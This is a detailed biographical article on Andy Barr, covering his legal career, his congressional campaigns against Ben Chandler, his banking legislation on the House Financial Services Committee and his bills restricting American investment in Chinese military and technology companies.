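# Andy Barr: Kentucky lawyer, congressman and senator-elect

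## Law practice, state government and election to Congress, 1996 to 2012

Garland Hale "Andy" Barr IV (born 1973) is an American lawyer and Republican politician from Lexington, Kentucky. He has represented Kentucky's 6th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2013. On 3 November 2026 he won the Senate seat of the retiring Mitch McConnell, for many years the Senate's Republican leader. He takes office on 3 January 2027.

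Barr did most of his congressional work in House committees. The Speaker refers each new bill to the committee that covers its subject, and most bills go no further. If a committee takes up a bill, its members usually hear witnesses, amend the text in a markup session, and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Committees also oversee the agencies in their field by calling officials to testify and, if necessary, subpoenaing documents. Subcommittees, which cover narrower subjects, can hold hearings and study bills, but only the full committee can send a bill to the House.

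The majority party supplies the chairman of every committee and subcommittee. A chairman chooses the hearings, invites most of the witnesses and directs the majority's staff, and the chairman of the full committee also decides which bills get a markup. The ranking member, who leads the minority party's members, organizes their questions and amendments and picks their witnesses but cannot schedule a hearing or a vote. A subcommittee chairman therefore has much more influence over what regulators must answer for in public than over what becomes law.

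Barr has served on the House Financial Services Committee, which writes laws on banks, securities, housing finance, sanctions and investment screening. He was the ranking member of its national security subcommittee while Democrats held the House, but never chaired it. Since 2023 he has chaired the Financial Institutions Subcommittee, which, according to his House office, oversees the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other regulators.

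### Training and private practice

Barr interned for McConnell as a student and earned a degree in government and philosophy from the University of Virginia in 1996. He then spent two years as a legislative assistant to Jim Talent, a Republican congressman from Missouri, and handled Talent's work on a health care task force. He received his law degree from the University of Kentucky in 2001.

Barr's first firm was Stites & Harbison in Lexington, where he did liability defense and business litigation. Vote Smart, a candidate-information group, says he started there in 2001, while other accounts say 2002. Steve Beshear, a Democrat who later became governor, was one of the lawyers he worked for and urged him to get involved in state politics. Barr left for state government in 2004, returned to practice at Kinkead & Stilz in April 2008, and moved to Miller Wells in 2011. He also taught constitutional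 and administrative law part-time at the University of Kentucky and Morehead State University.

Barr gives the fullest account of his law practice in *Raising the Barr on Financial Services*, a brochure for his 2024 bid to chair the full committee. He claims a decade of experience. He says he challenged administrative agencies' actions and worked as an insurance defense litigator, a lawyer who defends policyholders or their insurers against claims. He also lists transactional work on real estate and corporate deals and their financing, creditors' enforcement of their rights to collateral, and municipal bond issues. He names no client, case or deal. His private practice lasted seven or eight years by Vote Smart's dates, so he reaches a decade only if his time as a state lawyer counts.

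A published decision that names Barr as counsel comes from a 2003 election case. Ernie Fletcher, then the congressman for the 6th district, was running for governor on a joint ticket with Hunter Bates, McConnell's former chief of staff. Kentucky's constitution requires both candidates to have lived in the state for the six years before the election, and Bates had lived in northern Virginia from 1995 to 2002 while working for McConnell. Fletcher hired Barr and a colleague, Bradford Cowgill, to fight the challenge to Bates's eligibility. On 26 March a county circuit judge ruled against Bates, holding that residence meant where a person physically lived, and Bates withdrew the next day without appealing. Meredith (2006), in *Look Homeward Candidate*, argues that the judge should have considered Bates's domicile, the permanent home to which a person means to return, and that Bates would have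 won under that test.

The ruling put Fletcher's candidacy at risk. Robert Heleringer, a candidate for lieutenant governor on a rival ticket, sued to stop Fletcher from naming a new running mate. State law allowed a replacement after a death, a "disqualification" or a severe disabling condition. Heleringer argued that Bates could not have been disqualified because he had never been qualified, and that the ticket had never legally existed. Fletcher's lawyers answered that a properly filed ticket counts as valid until a court rules otherwise.

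The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled for Fletcher on 7 May, thirteen days before the primary. In *Robert L. Heleringer v. John Y. Brown III*, Chief Justice Lambert (2003) called it a close case, held that a court ruling could be a disqualification, and resolved the remaining doubt in favor of letting voters choose. All seven justices agreed on the result. The opinion lists Cowgill and Barr as Fletcher's counsel. Barr was then about two years out of law school.

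The opinion also names the state attorney general, A. B. "Ben" Chandler III, a Democrat whose office represented the election officials on Fletcher's side of the case. Chandler was also running for governor. Fletcher beat him that November and gave up his House seat, which Chandler won in a special election in February 2004. Barr later spent three years trying to take that seat.

### Counsel in the Fletcher administration

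Barr followed Fletcher into state government. He was briefly a special assistant, then served from 2004 to 2007 as general counsel of the Governor's Office for Local Development, the agency that dealt with cities and counties. In 2007 he moved up to deputy general counsel to the governor. In that job he wrote a defense of Fletcher's order to post the Ten Commandments in the state capitol alongside other historical documents. *Kentucky* (2009), from the Washington newspaper Roll Call, reported that he also helped defend Fletcher when the attorney general sued over the appointment of university trustees.

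A hiring scandal overshadowed the administration. Kentucky's merit system requires many state jobs to be filled based on qualifications. Greg Stumbo, the Democrat who succeeded Chandler as attorney general, investigated whether the administration had given such jobs to political supporters. A grand jury indicted Fletcher, and the case ended in a deal in which he admitted wrongdoing by his administration.

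The investigation did not implicate Barr, but an outreach program in the agency where he was general counsel, Local Initiatives for a New Kentucky (LINK), had been recruiting and vetting people for merit jobs. Barr told the Lexington Herald-Leader that LINK stopped after he briefed officials on an earlier state ethics opinion about what the hiring rules allowed. When the newspaper asked for any job recommendations LINK employees had made, he refused, citing an exemption in the Open Records Act for preliminary drafts, notes and correspondence.

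That leaves his account hard to check, since the papers he withheld are the ones most likely to show what LINK did and when it stopped. The Herald-Leader still came to believe the gist of it. In its 2010 primary endorsement, which NRCC's *Andy Barr Reaches 'Contender' Status* quotes, the paper described him as one of those who "counseled against politicizing merit system jobs." (The NRCC, or National Republican Congressional Committee, is the campaign arm of House Republicans.)

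Two other records disputes reached Attorney General Stumbo's office in 2007. In June, Barr denied a Courier-Journal reporter's request for written telephone messages taken for the governor, relying on a state appeals court precedent, and the Attorney General upheld the denial. In October, Barr told a different requester that the governor's office had no records matching the request. The Attorney General again found no violation, because an agency cannot hand over records it does not have, but called the office's apparent failure to preserve records "a subversion of the intent of the Act."

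### The first race against Chandler, 2010

Fletcher lost the 2007 election to Beshear, Barr's former colleague. Barr returned to private practice, and in November 2009 he announced that he would run against Chandler. John McCain, the Republican nominee for president, had carried the district by 12 points in 2008, but Chandler, a moderate, had won almost 65 percent of the vote on the same day. Barr won the six-way Republican primary in May 2010 with 64 percent of the vote.

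Barr attacked Chandler mainly over coal. Chandler had voted in 2009 for the House cap-and-trade bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and made companies hold tradable permits for them. The 6th district had no active mines, but many of its companies and families depended on the industry, and coal executives put Chandler on a list of "anti-coal incumbents." Barr also called the 2009 stimulus, which Chandler had voted for, a waste of taxpayers' money. He denounced the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis and that his own bills would later try to loosen. Chandler had voted against the act, so the two men differed less on it than Barr's rhetoric suggested. Barr broke with McConnell by calling for an end to earmarks, which direct federal money to projects in a member's own district.

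Democrats tried to make the race about Fletcher and revived the December 2007 records decision, as Roll Call recounted in *Past Open-Records Reprimand May Haunt Barr in Kentucky* (2010). A former deputy of Stumbo's told the newspaper there had been "certainly no compliance" with the records law when Barr worked for Fletcher. Barr's campaign manager replied that the decision put Barr in full compliance. Stumbo's office had found no violation but had faulted the record keeping, so neither account was quite right.

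Democratic ads also cited Barr's guilty plea, at 19, to possessing a fake driver's license. The Herald-Leader reported that he had later answered "No" on state job applications that asked about past convictions. Republicans responded by criticizing Chandler's voting record, which they said matched Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 93 percent of the time, and the $10,000 he had accepted from Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman then facing ethics accusations.

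Roll Call's *Kentucky* (2010) reported that in September, Chandler led by 20 points in his own campaign's poll, 14 in one from the Democrats' House campaign committee and 7 in one from Barr's pollster. All three overestimated his eventual margin. Chandler won by 119,812 votes to 119,164, a difference of 648 out of 239,223. Barr asked for a recanvass, in which officials recheck the totals from the voting machines without recounting the ballots, and gained one vote. He conceded on 12 November, ten days after the election, and did not seek a full recount.

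### The rematch, 2012

Barr opened his second campaign in June 2011 by telling Politico that he would have voted for the budget of Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee. The Associated Press, in *Andy Barr To Take On Ben Chandler Again* (2011), described the budget as a plan to cut federal spending by $5 trillion or more over ten years. People then aged 54 or younger would get a voucher-style payment toward private insurance in place of traditional Medicare, and Medicaid would shrink sharply. Chandler said voters would choose whether to save Social Security and Medicare "or to end them." Barr replied that the real threat was politicians who ignored the debt, and promised to protect current seniors and those near retirement. Chandler had a fair point about Medicare for younger workers, but not about Social Security, which the plan did not change.

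In February 2012 Barr emailed supporters to ask for help in stopping a redistricting bill that he said would protect Chandler. One observer of state politics told Roll Call that the appeal was "STUPID", since donors might conclude that Barr could not win (*Kentucky*, 2012). The map passed, and in July another Roll Call item, also titled *Kentucky* (2012), reported that many influential Kentucky Republicans saw his campaign as "something of a lost cause" and thought his best chance had been in 2010. It also cited a Republican poll from late June in which Chandler led by only 47 to 42 and 51 percent of voters were ready to give a new person a chance.

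Coal was also an issue again. Barr attacked President Barack Obama's coal policies in a short speech at the Republican convention. Chandler did not attend the Democratic convention. When a Barr ad presented a mining executive from outside the district as a local coal miner, Chandler's campaign said the man was "not a miner." The executive produced his miner's certificates and threatened to sue for defamation. Democrats again ran ads about Fletcher and the fake license.

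Barr won by 11,784 votes. The totals below come from Ballotpedia's *Kentucky's 6th Congressional District elections, 2012*.

| Year | Chandler | Republican | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 203,764 (64.7%) | Larson, 111,378 (35.3%) | none | 315,142 |
| 2010 | 119,812 (50.1%) | Barr, 119,164 (49.8%) | 247 (0.1%) | 239,223 |
| 2012 | 141,438 (46.7%) | Barr, 153,222 (50.6%) | 8,340 (2.8%) | 303,000 |

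### Why the result changed

The new district lines helped Chandler, so redistricting cannot explain Barr's win. The election-reform group FairVote estimated the district's partisan balance at 60 to 40 Republican before the change and 58 to 42 after it, according to Ballotpedia. Registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 289,420 to 162,652, though party registration in central Kentucky is a poor guide to how people vote for federal office. The independent, Randolph Vance, did not decide the race either, since Barr would still have won by 3,444 votes if all of Vance's voters had chosen Chandler.

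About 64,000 more people voted in 2012 than in 2010, and Barr's total rose by 34,058 against Chandler's 21,626, though the district's boundaries had changed, so the two electorates were not quite the same. Some observers had expected a presidential year to help Chandler keep his seat by bringing back Democrats who had sat out 2010. In 2008, when even more people voted than in 2012 and Obama was also on the ballot, Chandler beat a weaker opponent by 29 points, so high turnout was not in itself bad for him.

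Money may have had a small effect on the result. Barr raised about $806,000 in the third quarter of 2012 to Chandler's $504,000, but Chandler's campaign spent slightly more between the April report and late October, $1.56 million to Barr's $1.48 million. Independent groups spent more than $1 million supporting Barr, enough for the Sunlight Foundation, which tracked political spending, to list the district among four where outside money may have secured the result. Democrats had outside help too, since Sousouris (2012), in *Kentucky*, listed both parties' House campaign committees among the groups spending there.

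As the table shows, Chandler's share fell by 14.6 points between 2008 and 2010 and by only 3.4 more in 2012. Because the 2010 race was virtually tied, a small further shift was enough to decide the rematch. The most likely cause of that shift was Obama's unpopularity in the district. In the May 2012 Democratic primary, "uncommitted" beat the president in 12 of the district's 19 counties, according to NRCC's *ICYMI*, and in the June poll Obama trailed Mitt Romney there by eight points. To win, Chandler needed many Romney voters to split their tickets, but by 2010 he had already lost much of his support across party lines. Obama's effect is hard to separate from that of the cap-and-trade vote, since Barr had spent the campaign linking the two.

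## Banking law and oversight on the House Financial Services Committee, 2013 to 2026

Barr joined the House Financial Services Committee in his first term. His party has controlled the House since then, except from January 2019 to January 2023. Voters re-elected him six times, by 16 to 29 points except in 2018, when he beat Amy McGrath, a former Marine fighter pilot, by 3.2 points. Outside finance, he spent more than six years promoting the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which created a national authority to write anti-doping and racetrack safety rules.

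Many of Barr's banking bills would have loosened rules made under the Dodd-Frank Act or given Congress more control over the agencies that enforce them. The clearest success was a narrow measure on rural mortgages, which Congress passed as part of a highway law.

### Committee posts

Barr first chaired a subcommittee in 2017. The House Financial Services Committee's *Membership and Organization of the Committee on Financial Services* (2019) lists him as chairman of Monetary Policy and Trade for 2017 and 2018. After Democrats took the House, he became ranking member of Oversight and Investigations, as ABA Banking Journal's *House Financial Services Subcommittee Chairmen, Ranking Members Named* (2019) reported that January. He kept the post in early 2021, but on 18 May Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, moved him to ranking member of the national security subcommittee.

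Barr became chairman of the Financial Institutions Subcommittee when Republicans regained the House, under the House Financial Services Committee's resolution of 1 February 2023, *Electing Majority Members to the subcommittees of the Committee on Financial Services* (2023). He kept the chairmanship in 2025, according to the committee's *Chairman Hill Announces Subcommittee Vice Chairs and Member Assignments* (2025).

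| Period | Barr's post | Chairman of the national security subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Chairman, Monetary Policy and Trade | Stevan Pearce (panel then called Terrorism and Illicit Finance) |
| 2019 to May 2021 | Ranking member, Oversight and Investigations | Emanuel Cleaver, then Jim Himes |
| May 2021 to January 2023 | Ranking member, National Security, International Development and Monetary Policy | Jim Himes |
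| 2023–24 | Chairman, Financial Institutions and Monetary Policy | Blaine Luetkemeyer |
| 2025–26 | Chairman, Financial Institutions | Warren Davidson |

Barr was an ordinary member of the national security subcommittee under both Luetkemeyer and Davidson, and never chaired it. The claim that he did probably began with his own office, which said in a May 2021 press release, *U.S. Congressman Andy Barr Named Ranking Member of House Financial Services Subcommittee*, that he had chaired "this subcommittee" in 2017 and 2018. The local television station WTVQ repeated the claim in its report *Congressman Barr named Ranking Member of financial subcommittee*.

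In January 2019 the new Democratic majority abolished Barr's subcommittee, Monetary Policy and Trade. According to the House Financial Services Committee staff memo *Full Committee Organizational Meeting on January 30, 2019* (2019), monetary policy, trade, the International Monetary Fund and international investment moved to Pearce's old subcommittee, Terrorism and Illicit Finance, which was renamed at the same time. The national security subcommittee is therefore a continuation of Pearce's panel, with the subjects of Barr's added.

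Republicans divided those subjects again in 2023. The House Financial Services Committee's rules for that Congress gave domestic monetary policy to Barr's subcommittee and left sanctions and international investment with Luetkemeyer's, so Barr's bills on China fell mainly under Luetkemeyer's subcommittee. In 2025 monetary policy was dropped from the name and listed duties of Barr's subcommittee, which still oversees the Federal Reserve as a bank regulator.

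Barr said in his 2024 brochure that he had led the subcommittee responsible for monetary policy "for three terms." That is fair if it includes his time as ranking member, when a Democrat chaired the subcommittee.

### Rural mortgages, 2013 to 2015

In July 2013 Barr introduced H.R. 2672, a bill on how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) decided which counties were rural. Dodd-Frank had created the CFPB to regulate consumer lending, and a county's rural status affected which mortgages a small bank could safely offer.

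Dodd-Frank requires mortgage lenders to check that a borrower can repay. Lenders can comply by making a "qualified mortgage," a loan without certain risky features. Balloon loans, which have modest payments for some years and then require the remaining balance all at once, do not normally qualify. The CFPB made an exception for small lenders that made at least half of their covered mortgages on properties in rural or underserved areas, as JD Supra's *CFPB issues interim final rule* explains.

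The CFPB's January 2013 rule classified whole counties as rural or non-rural, using definitions from the White House budget office. Small banks in a thinly populated county could lose the exception if the county counted as non-rural.

Barr's bill let anyone who lived or did business in a state contest the label by asking the CFPB to treat a place there as rural. The first version covered counties, and the version the House passed covered any "area." The CFPB would weigh the request against listed criteria and invite public comment. It would then have 90 days to grant or deny the request and publish its reasons, according to the official summary on GovInfo. The process would expire after two years.

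The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2013), which represents state regulators, supported the idea, writing that some aspects of lending needed local flexibility and did not suit a "nationwide, broad brush approach." Credit unions also supported it, because it would help small lenders offer balloon loans in underserved areas. But Americans for Financial Reform (2014), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned that the bill would give lenders more room to sidestep the ability-to-repay rules.

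The coalition was right that the exception carries a risk for borrowers, who may lose their homes if they cannot refinance when the balloon payment falls due. But the bill did not relabel any county itself, and the CFPB could turn down a weak request. That may be why the bill drew so little opposition in Congress. The committee approved it 55–1, and Maxine Waters, its top Democrat, spoke for the bill on the House floor (Congressional Record, 2014).

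The House passed the bill in May 2014, but the Senate did not. Barr tried again in 2015 with H.R. 1259, which the committee approved that spring. In December 2015 Congress enacted the measure as part of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, a law mostly about roads and transit.

By then the CFPB had dealt with part of the complaint on its own. In September 2015 it widened its definition of "rural" to include census blocks outside urban areas, so a rural corner of a mostly urban county could now count. The CFPB still opened the application process, which ran until 4 December 2017. A second part of the law, which probably mattered more, loosened the requirement that half of a small lender's mortgages be in rural or underserved areas, and no one had to apply for that change to take effect.

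### Collateralized loan obligations and the Volcker Rule, 2014

Barr's next notable bill, H.R. 4167, was more technical and more valuable to banks. It concerned the Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that bars banks from speculative trading with their own money and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who proposed the rule, argued that such speculation had played a key role in the 2008 crisis.

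A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) is a fund that sells notes to investors and uses the money to buy loans made to many companies. The safest notes get paid first, and the riskiest absorb the first losses. Banks mostly think of the safe notes as lending, but some of those notes gave their holders a say in removing or replacing the manager who picks the loans. Under the Volcker Rule, that right could make a note count as an "ownership interest" in a fund.

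Suppose a bank paid $100 million in 2012 for the safest notes of a CLO, due for repayment in 2019. The notes have paid interest on time and give the bank no share in the fund's profits, but they do give it a vote on replacing the manager for misconduct. Because of that vote, the bank has to sell the notes before the Volcker Rule takes effect in July 2015. If other banks are selling similar notes and the price falls to 96 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $4 million, though none of the companies whose loans back the notes has missed a payment.

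Barr's bill would have let the bank keep the notes because it protected CLO debt issued before 31 January 2014. If the companies repaid their loans, the bank would get its full $100 million in 2019. Under a second provision, which had no cut-off date, the right to vote on removing a manager for cause, or on choosing the replacement, would no longer count as ownership if the note carried no other ownership rights. The bill would therefore have changed the rule for new holdings too, although its supporters presented it mainly as relief for existing ones.

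The securities industry's trade group, SIFMA, said recent guidance from the Federal Reserve was too limited to prevent unnecessary losses. House Republicans argued that forced sales would disrupt a market that had financed companies such as Delta Air Lines and Dollar General, and said CLOs had historically defaulted at a rate below 1 percent. Barr said the bill would keep financing affordable for employers.

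The argument against the exemption is that the bank in the example keeps the risk along with the notes. If a deep recession cut their value to 85 cents on the dollar, the bank would lose $15 million, and the deposit insurance fund would be exposed if the bank failed. The low default rate in the past is some reassurance, but mortgage securities also had a good record before 2008. The cut-off date was also generous. Regulators issued the final Volcker Rule in December 2013, so a bank could have read the rule, bought CLO notes in January 2014 and still claimed the exemption.

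The argument about forced losses is still a good one for notes bought before anyone knew how regulators would define ownership. An earlier cut-off would have solved most of that problem. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 29 April 2014. It went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day and got no further.

Barr had more success with manufactured housing. In 2017 the House passed his bill to stop treating mobile home sellers as mortgage originators under the Truth in Lending Act, and Congress put a similar exemption into its 2018 banking law.

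### Retirement plans and President Biden's first veto, 2023

Barr's first prominent measure as chairman of the Financial Institutions Subcommittee was about pensions. Federal law requires managers of workplace retirement plans to invest prudently and solely in the interest of savers. In 2020 the Labor Department under President Trump told them to decide on financial factors alone. In late 2022 President Biden's Labor Department replaced that rule with one that let managers consider climate change and other environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors when these were relevant to risk and return. They could also use wider social benefits to choose between investments that served savers equally well. The new rule did not require any plan to offer an ESG fund.

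In February 2023 Barr introduced H.J. Res. 30 to overturn the 2022 rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities in both houses, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The president can veto the resolution. Barr's measure would only have removed the rule and restored the older wording. It would not have banned ESG investing in retirement plans, as some summaries say.

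Barr argued that the rule would politicize retirement savings and reduce returns. Biden answered that managers should be free to consider investments affected by climate change or by overpaid executives. Both men accepted in principle that savers' financial interests come first, but they disagreed about whether climate and executive pay are financial matters. Biden had the better argument on that question, since a flood can damage a property company's earnings whatever anyone thinks of climate policy. Barr's worry makes more sense for the tie-breaking clause, because managers have some discretion in deciding when two investments are equal.

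Both houses passed the resolution, and on 20 March 2023 Biden vetoed it, the first veto of the presidency. Congress did not override it.

Barr followed it with two related bills. One, which the House passed, would have required investment advisers to put financial returns ahead of ESG goals. The other would have stopped banks from refusing lawful, creditworthy businesses for political reasons. Barr had already warned in early 2021 that restricting energy companies' access to capital could cost Kentucky thousands of jobs, according to his office's *Congressman Barr Continues as the Ranking Member*. The lending bill is in tension with his usual case against regulation, since it would have the government second-guess a private bank's choice of customers.

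### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other bills, 2023 and 2024

Congress has argued about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) since creating it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Selected Legislation in the 113th Congress* describes a dispute between supporters, who see the agency as an important protector against predatory companies, and critics, who see it as unaccountable and believe it makes credit harder to get. Barr is firmly among the critics.

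The argument centers on the CFPB's funding. Most agencies ask Congress for money every year, but the CFPB draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that this arrangement is constitutional, so anyone who wants to change it has to change the law.

Barr's CFPB Transparency and Accountability Reform Act would have put the agency's budget under annual appropriations. The CFPB would have had to request money each year, and Congress could have granted less or attached conditions, such as barring the agency from spending money on a particular regulation. Barr said the bill would "give oversight powers back to Congress."

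That description is reasonable, but opponents fear that an agency that brings cases against large lenders would have to seek funding every year from politicians whom those lenders lobby. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation do not depend on annual appropriations either, partly to protect them from that kind of pressure. Supporters can reply that Congress sets the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has remained an active regulator. The committee approved Barr's bill, but it did not become law.

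Two of his other bills from those years concerned bank regulators. The Bank Resilience and Regulatory Improvement Act, which also passed the committee, was meant, in his words, to hold the regulators to "high transparency and accountability standards." The Banking Regulator International Reporting Act, which passed the House, would have required regulators to report to Congress on their dealings with international bodies such as the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on standards for bank capital. Barr also held subcommittee hearings on how the agencies review bank mergers and on how international standards affect American banks.

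### The contest for the full committee, 2024

McHenry had reached his party's term limit as chairman and was leaving Congress. Four Republicans wanted to succeed him: Barr, French Hill of Arkansas, Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma. The Republican Steering Committee, a group of about 30 party leaders and regional representatives, would choose among them.

Barr ran as a defender of free markets when some Republicans had grown suspicious of them. "Free market capitalism is 'America First,'" he told colleagues in his brochure. He promised an American Dream Act in the first 100 days, which would cut financial regulation, encourage financial technology and digital assets, and change housing finance. It would also "dismantle and reform the CFPB," two aims that seem to conflict. The brochure also promoted his bills to restrict American investment in China, an exception to free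 markets that he defended on national security grounds.

On the morning of the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Money, Connections Propel Barr in House Financial Services Race* (2024) gave Barr the edge in a tight race for chairman because of his fundraising and his ties to party leaders. Fundraising matters in these races because candidates are expected to help pay for their colleagues' campaigns. It also invites suspicion, since financial companies routinely donate to members of the committee that writes their rules.

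Donations alone do not prove that Barr changed his views to please donors. He was already denouncing Dodd-Frank in 2010, before he could vote on banking law, and donors may prefer candidates who already agree with them. It is harder to rule out that donations influenced his priorities. The CLO bill had strong support from the banking industry and addressed a problem that few voters in central Kentucky are likely to have raised with him.

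Hill won the chairmanship on 12 December 2024. According to The Hill's *Hill to chair House Financial Services Committee*, the contest went to a second ballot after Lucas dropped out on the first. The result surprised some members because Barr was close to Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, while Hill's ties were to Kevin McCarthy, who had lost the speakership in 2023.

The Steering Committee did not explain its choice. Hill's expertise in cryptocurrency may have helped, since he had led a bill on digital assets and the incoming Trump administration cared about the subject. He had also run a bank in Little Rock and worked at the Treasury, according to the Washington Examiner's *French Hill wins race to lead House Financial Services Committee*. Barr had advertised himself as the only lawyer in the race.

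In January 2025, Hill reappointed Barr to lead the Financial Institutions Subcommittee. Barr's office said he would use the post to help small banks and to resist burdensome rules and "unfounded enforcement actions." With a Republican in the White House, his allies now chose the heads of the agencies he oversaw.

He still needed Hill's consent for most of what he did. Under the rules that the House Financial Services Committee (2025) adopted that month, a subcommittee chairman needs the full committee chairman's approval to set a hearing date. The full committee chairman can also take a bill away from a subcommittee at any time.

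## From sanctions to limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, 2020 to 2026

Barr's most important legislation concerns outbound investment, the money that Americans put into foreign companies. The federal government has long screened incoming foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, but until recently it put few limits on money going out.

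Congress can limit outbound investment in two ways. An entity-based approach restricts dealings with companies that the government has named on a list. A sector-based approach restricts investment in any company working on certain technologies, such as AI or advanced chips, or requires investors to report it. With a list, investors know exactly which companies to avoid, but it doesn't cover start-ups that officials have not heard of. A sector rule covers those start-ups, but investors have to find out what each company does. Barr long preferred lists but later sponsored a bill that used both approaches.

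Barr's bills dealt with money and sanctions. Export controls are a separate tool, which the Commerce Department uses to limit the goods and technology that Chinese companies can get, whoever owns those companies. In November 2026, the department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

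### Sanctions bills, 2020 to 2023

Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, appointed Barr to the party's China Task Force in May 2020. Barr co-chaired its subgroup on competitiveness, according to his office's *Chinese Communist Party's State-Run Media Will Not Silence Congressman Andy Barr* (2020). That October he joined McCarthy and the task force's chairman, Michael McCaul of Texas, in introducing a broad bill on threats from China.

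In November 2020 President Trump restricted American trading in the shares of certain Chinese military companies. President Biden extended the policy to surveillance companies in 2021 and put the Treasury Department in charge of the list. But the restrictions covered only publicly traded securities, so Americans could still do business with companies on the list or finance them in other ways.

In September 2021 Barr introduced H.R. 5326, which would have imposed full blocking sanctions on Chinese military and surveillance companies. These sanctions freeze a company's property in American hands and forbid Americans from almost any transaction with it. All 21 cosponsors were Republicans. Ripon Advance reported that Barr said the bill would confront the threat "without trying to beat China by becoming China," by which he meant keeping American markets free.

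Barr tried again in February 2023 with H.R. 760. His *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 760* (2023) is the version he took to the Financial Services Committee that September. Treasury would have had to decide every year whether the companies on its list knowingly had significant operations in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors. The president would have had to block any company that did. Treasury could have paid particular attention to work on AI and semiconductors, but such work alone would not have been a reason for sanctions. The president could have waived the sanctions for a year at a time, and the power to impose them would have expired after seven years at most.

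Barr told the committee that the existing investment restrictions had achieved little. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, had reported double-digit growth in gross profits since going on the list. "This fixation on investment has distracted us from securing real results," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Advances China Sanctions Bill Seen as ‘Most Severe’ Ever Considered* (2023). He expected even the threat of sanctions to scare off banks and suppliers around the world.

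SMIC's profits show that a company can prosper without American shareholders, though the listing might have slowed their growth. Blocking sanctions would have hurt SMIC much more, since they also cut off suppliers and customers. But Barr's bill exempted imports of goods, so listed companies could have kept some of their American sales.

Waters supported the bill, and the committee approved it by voice vote. The committee did not send its formal report to the House until December 2024, too late for the bill to advance in that Congress.

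### The letter against the Senate's rule, November 2023

The Senate preferred a sector-based rule. In July 2023 it voted 91–6 to add one to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law to which Congress often attaches other measures. Americans would have had to notify the government before investing in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and some other technologies. In August, Biden ordered Treasury to set up a similar program that would also ban some investments.

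On 29 November, McHenry, the chairman of the Financial Services Committee, and all six of his subcommittee chairmen, including Barr, objected to the Senate's rule. In a letter to the leaders of the armed services committees, they called it "a misconception that U.S. investors are fueling China's economic growth" (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). They wrote that China was the world's largest exporter of capital and might have $6 trillion in foreign exchange reserves. American venture investment there had fallen to a ten-year low.

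The chairmen also argued that American investors bring influence and information. "We want Americans on the boards of Chinese companies," they wrote, warning that Chinese citizens would take those seats under the Senate's rule. They said China was "in no way dependent" on American capital, so only sanctions that cut off revenue and technology could weaken its military companies. They recommended H.R. 760 instead, and took Treasury's worry that the bill could have "catastrophic" consequences for China as a sign that it would work.

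The argument for sanctions was reasonable for large companies such as Huawei, which depend on sales and imported technology. The argument about board seats was much weaker, because the Senate's rule required only notice and an American could still have bought a seat on a Chinese board. Investors can also help a start-up in ways that export controls may not cover, such as recruiting managers or introducing customers, though the chairmen said those controls already stopped Americans from passing on know-how.

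Many Republicans disagreed with the chairmen. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had just written to the same leaders with Senator Dan Sullivan and 41 colleagues, asking them to keep the rule and ideally strengthen it. (The House created the select committee in 2023 to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Barr is a member.) McCaul had his own sector-based bill, which would have banned some investments outright. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Meeks Introduce Bill to Restrict Outbound Investment* (2023), he said of China's military technology, "U.S. dollars should not help those efforts." The Foreign Affairs Committee approved his bill unanimously on the day of the chairmen's letter.

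Speaker Mike Johnson kept the Senate's rule out of the NDAA anyway. In *Mistake*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burack and Beaver (2024) blamed McHenry and "a few cronies" for protecting Wall Street, but did not name Barr. They pointed out that the rule would only have required disclosure of some investments in Chinese military technology.

Barr already sounded more flexible than the letter. Two days after it, Bloomberg's *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023) quoted him calling action on outbound investment "a national security imperative," though he wanted to avoid harming American competitiveness. Johnson assigned him, McHenry, McCaul, Gallagher and Scalise to work out a compromise in early 2024.

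### The COINS and FIGHT China bills, 2024 and 2025

On 24 December 2024, Barr and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the select committee, introduced the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Senators John Cornyn and Tim Scott introduced a companion bill. In March 2025, Barr and Cornyn introduced a new version, the FIGHT China Act (H.R. 2246 in the House).

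The Ripon Society's *Barr Protects U.S. Investments from CCP Influence Through COINS Act* describes a breakfast that month at which Barr explained the COINS bill's three titles. Title I kept his entity-based approach and let Treasury impose full blocking sanctions on Chinese military companies. Title II added sector-based limits. Title III was meant to coordinate the government's lists of Chinese companies, with an annual report to Congress on which companies deserved sanctions or investment limits.

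He said Title II responded to the select committee's concern that Title I "doesn't get at these early-stage companies," which raise money privately from venture capital and private equity funds. That is a good reason to add a sector-based rule, since a list will usually miss new companies. It is also the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his position. He did not return to the letter's argument about board seats.

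The change probably became easier once McHenry had left Congress and Trump had told agencies, in February 2025, to consider expanding the existing limits on investment in China. But Barr had already promoted investment restrictions during his 2024 campaign to chair the Financial Services Committee, so he was not simply following Trump.

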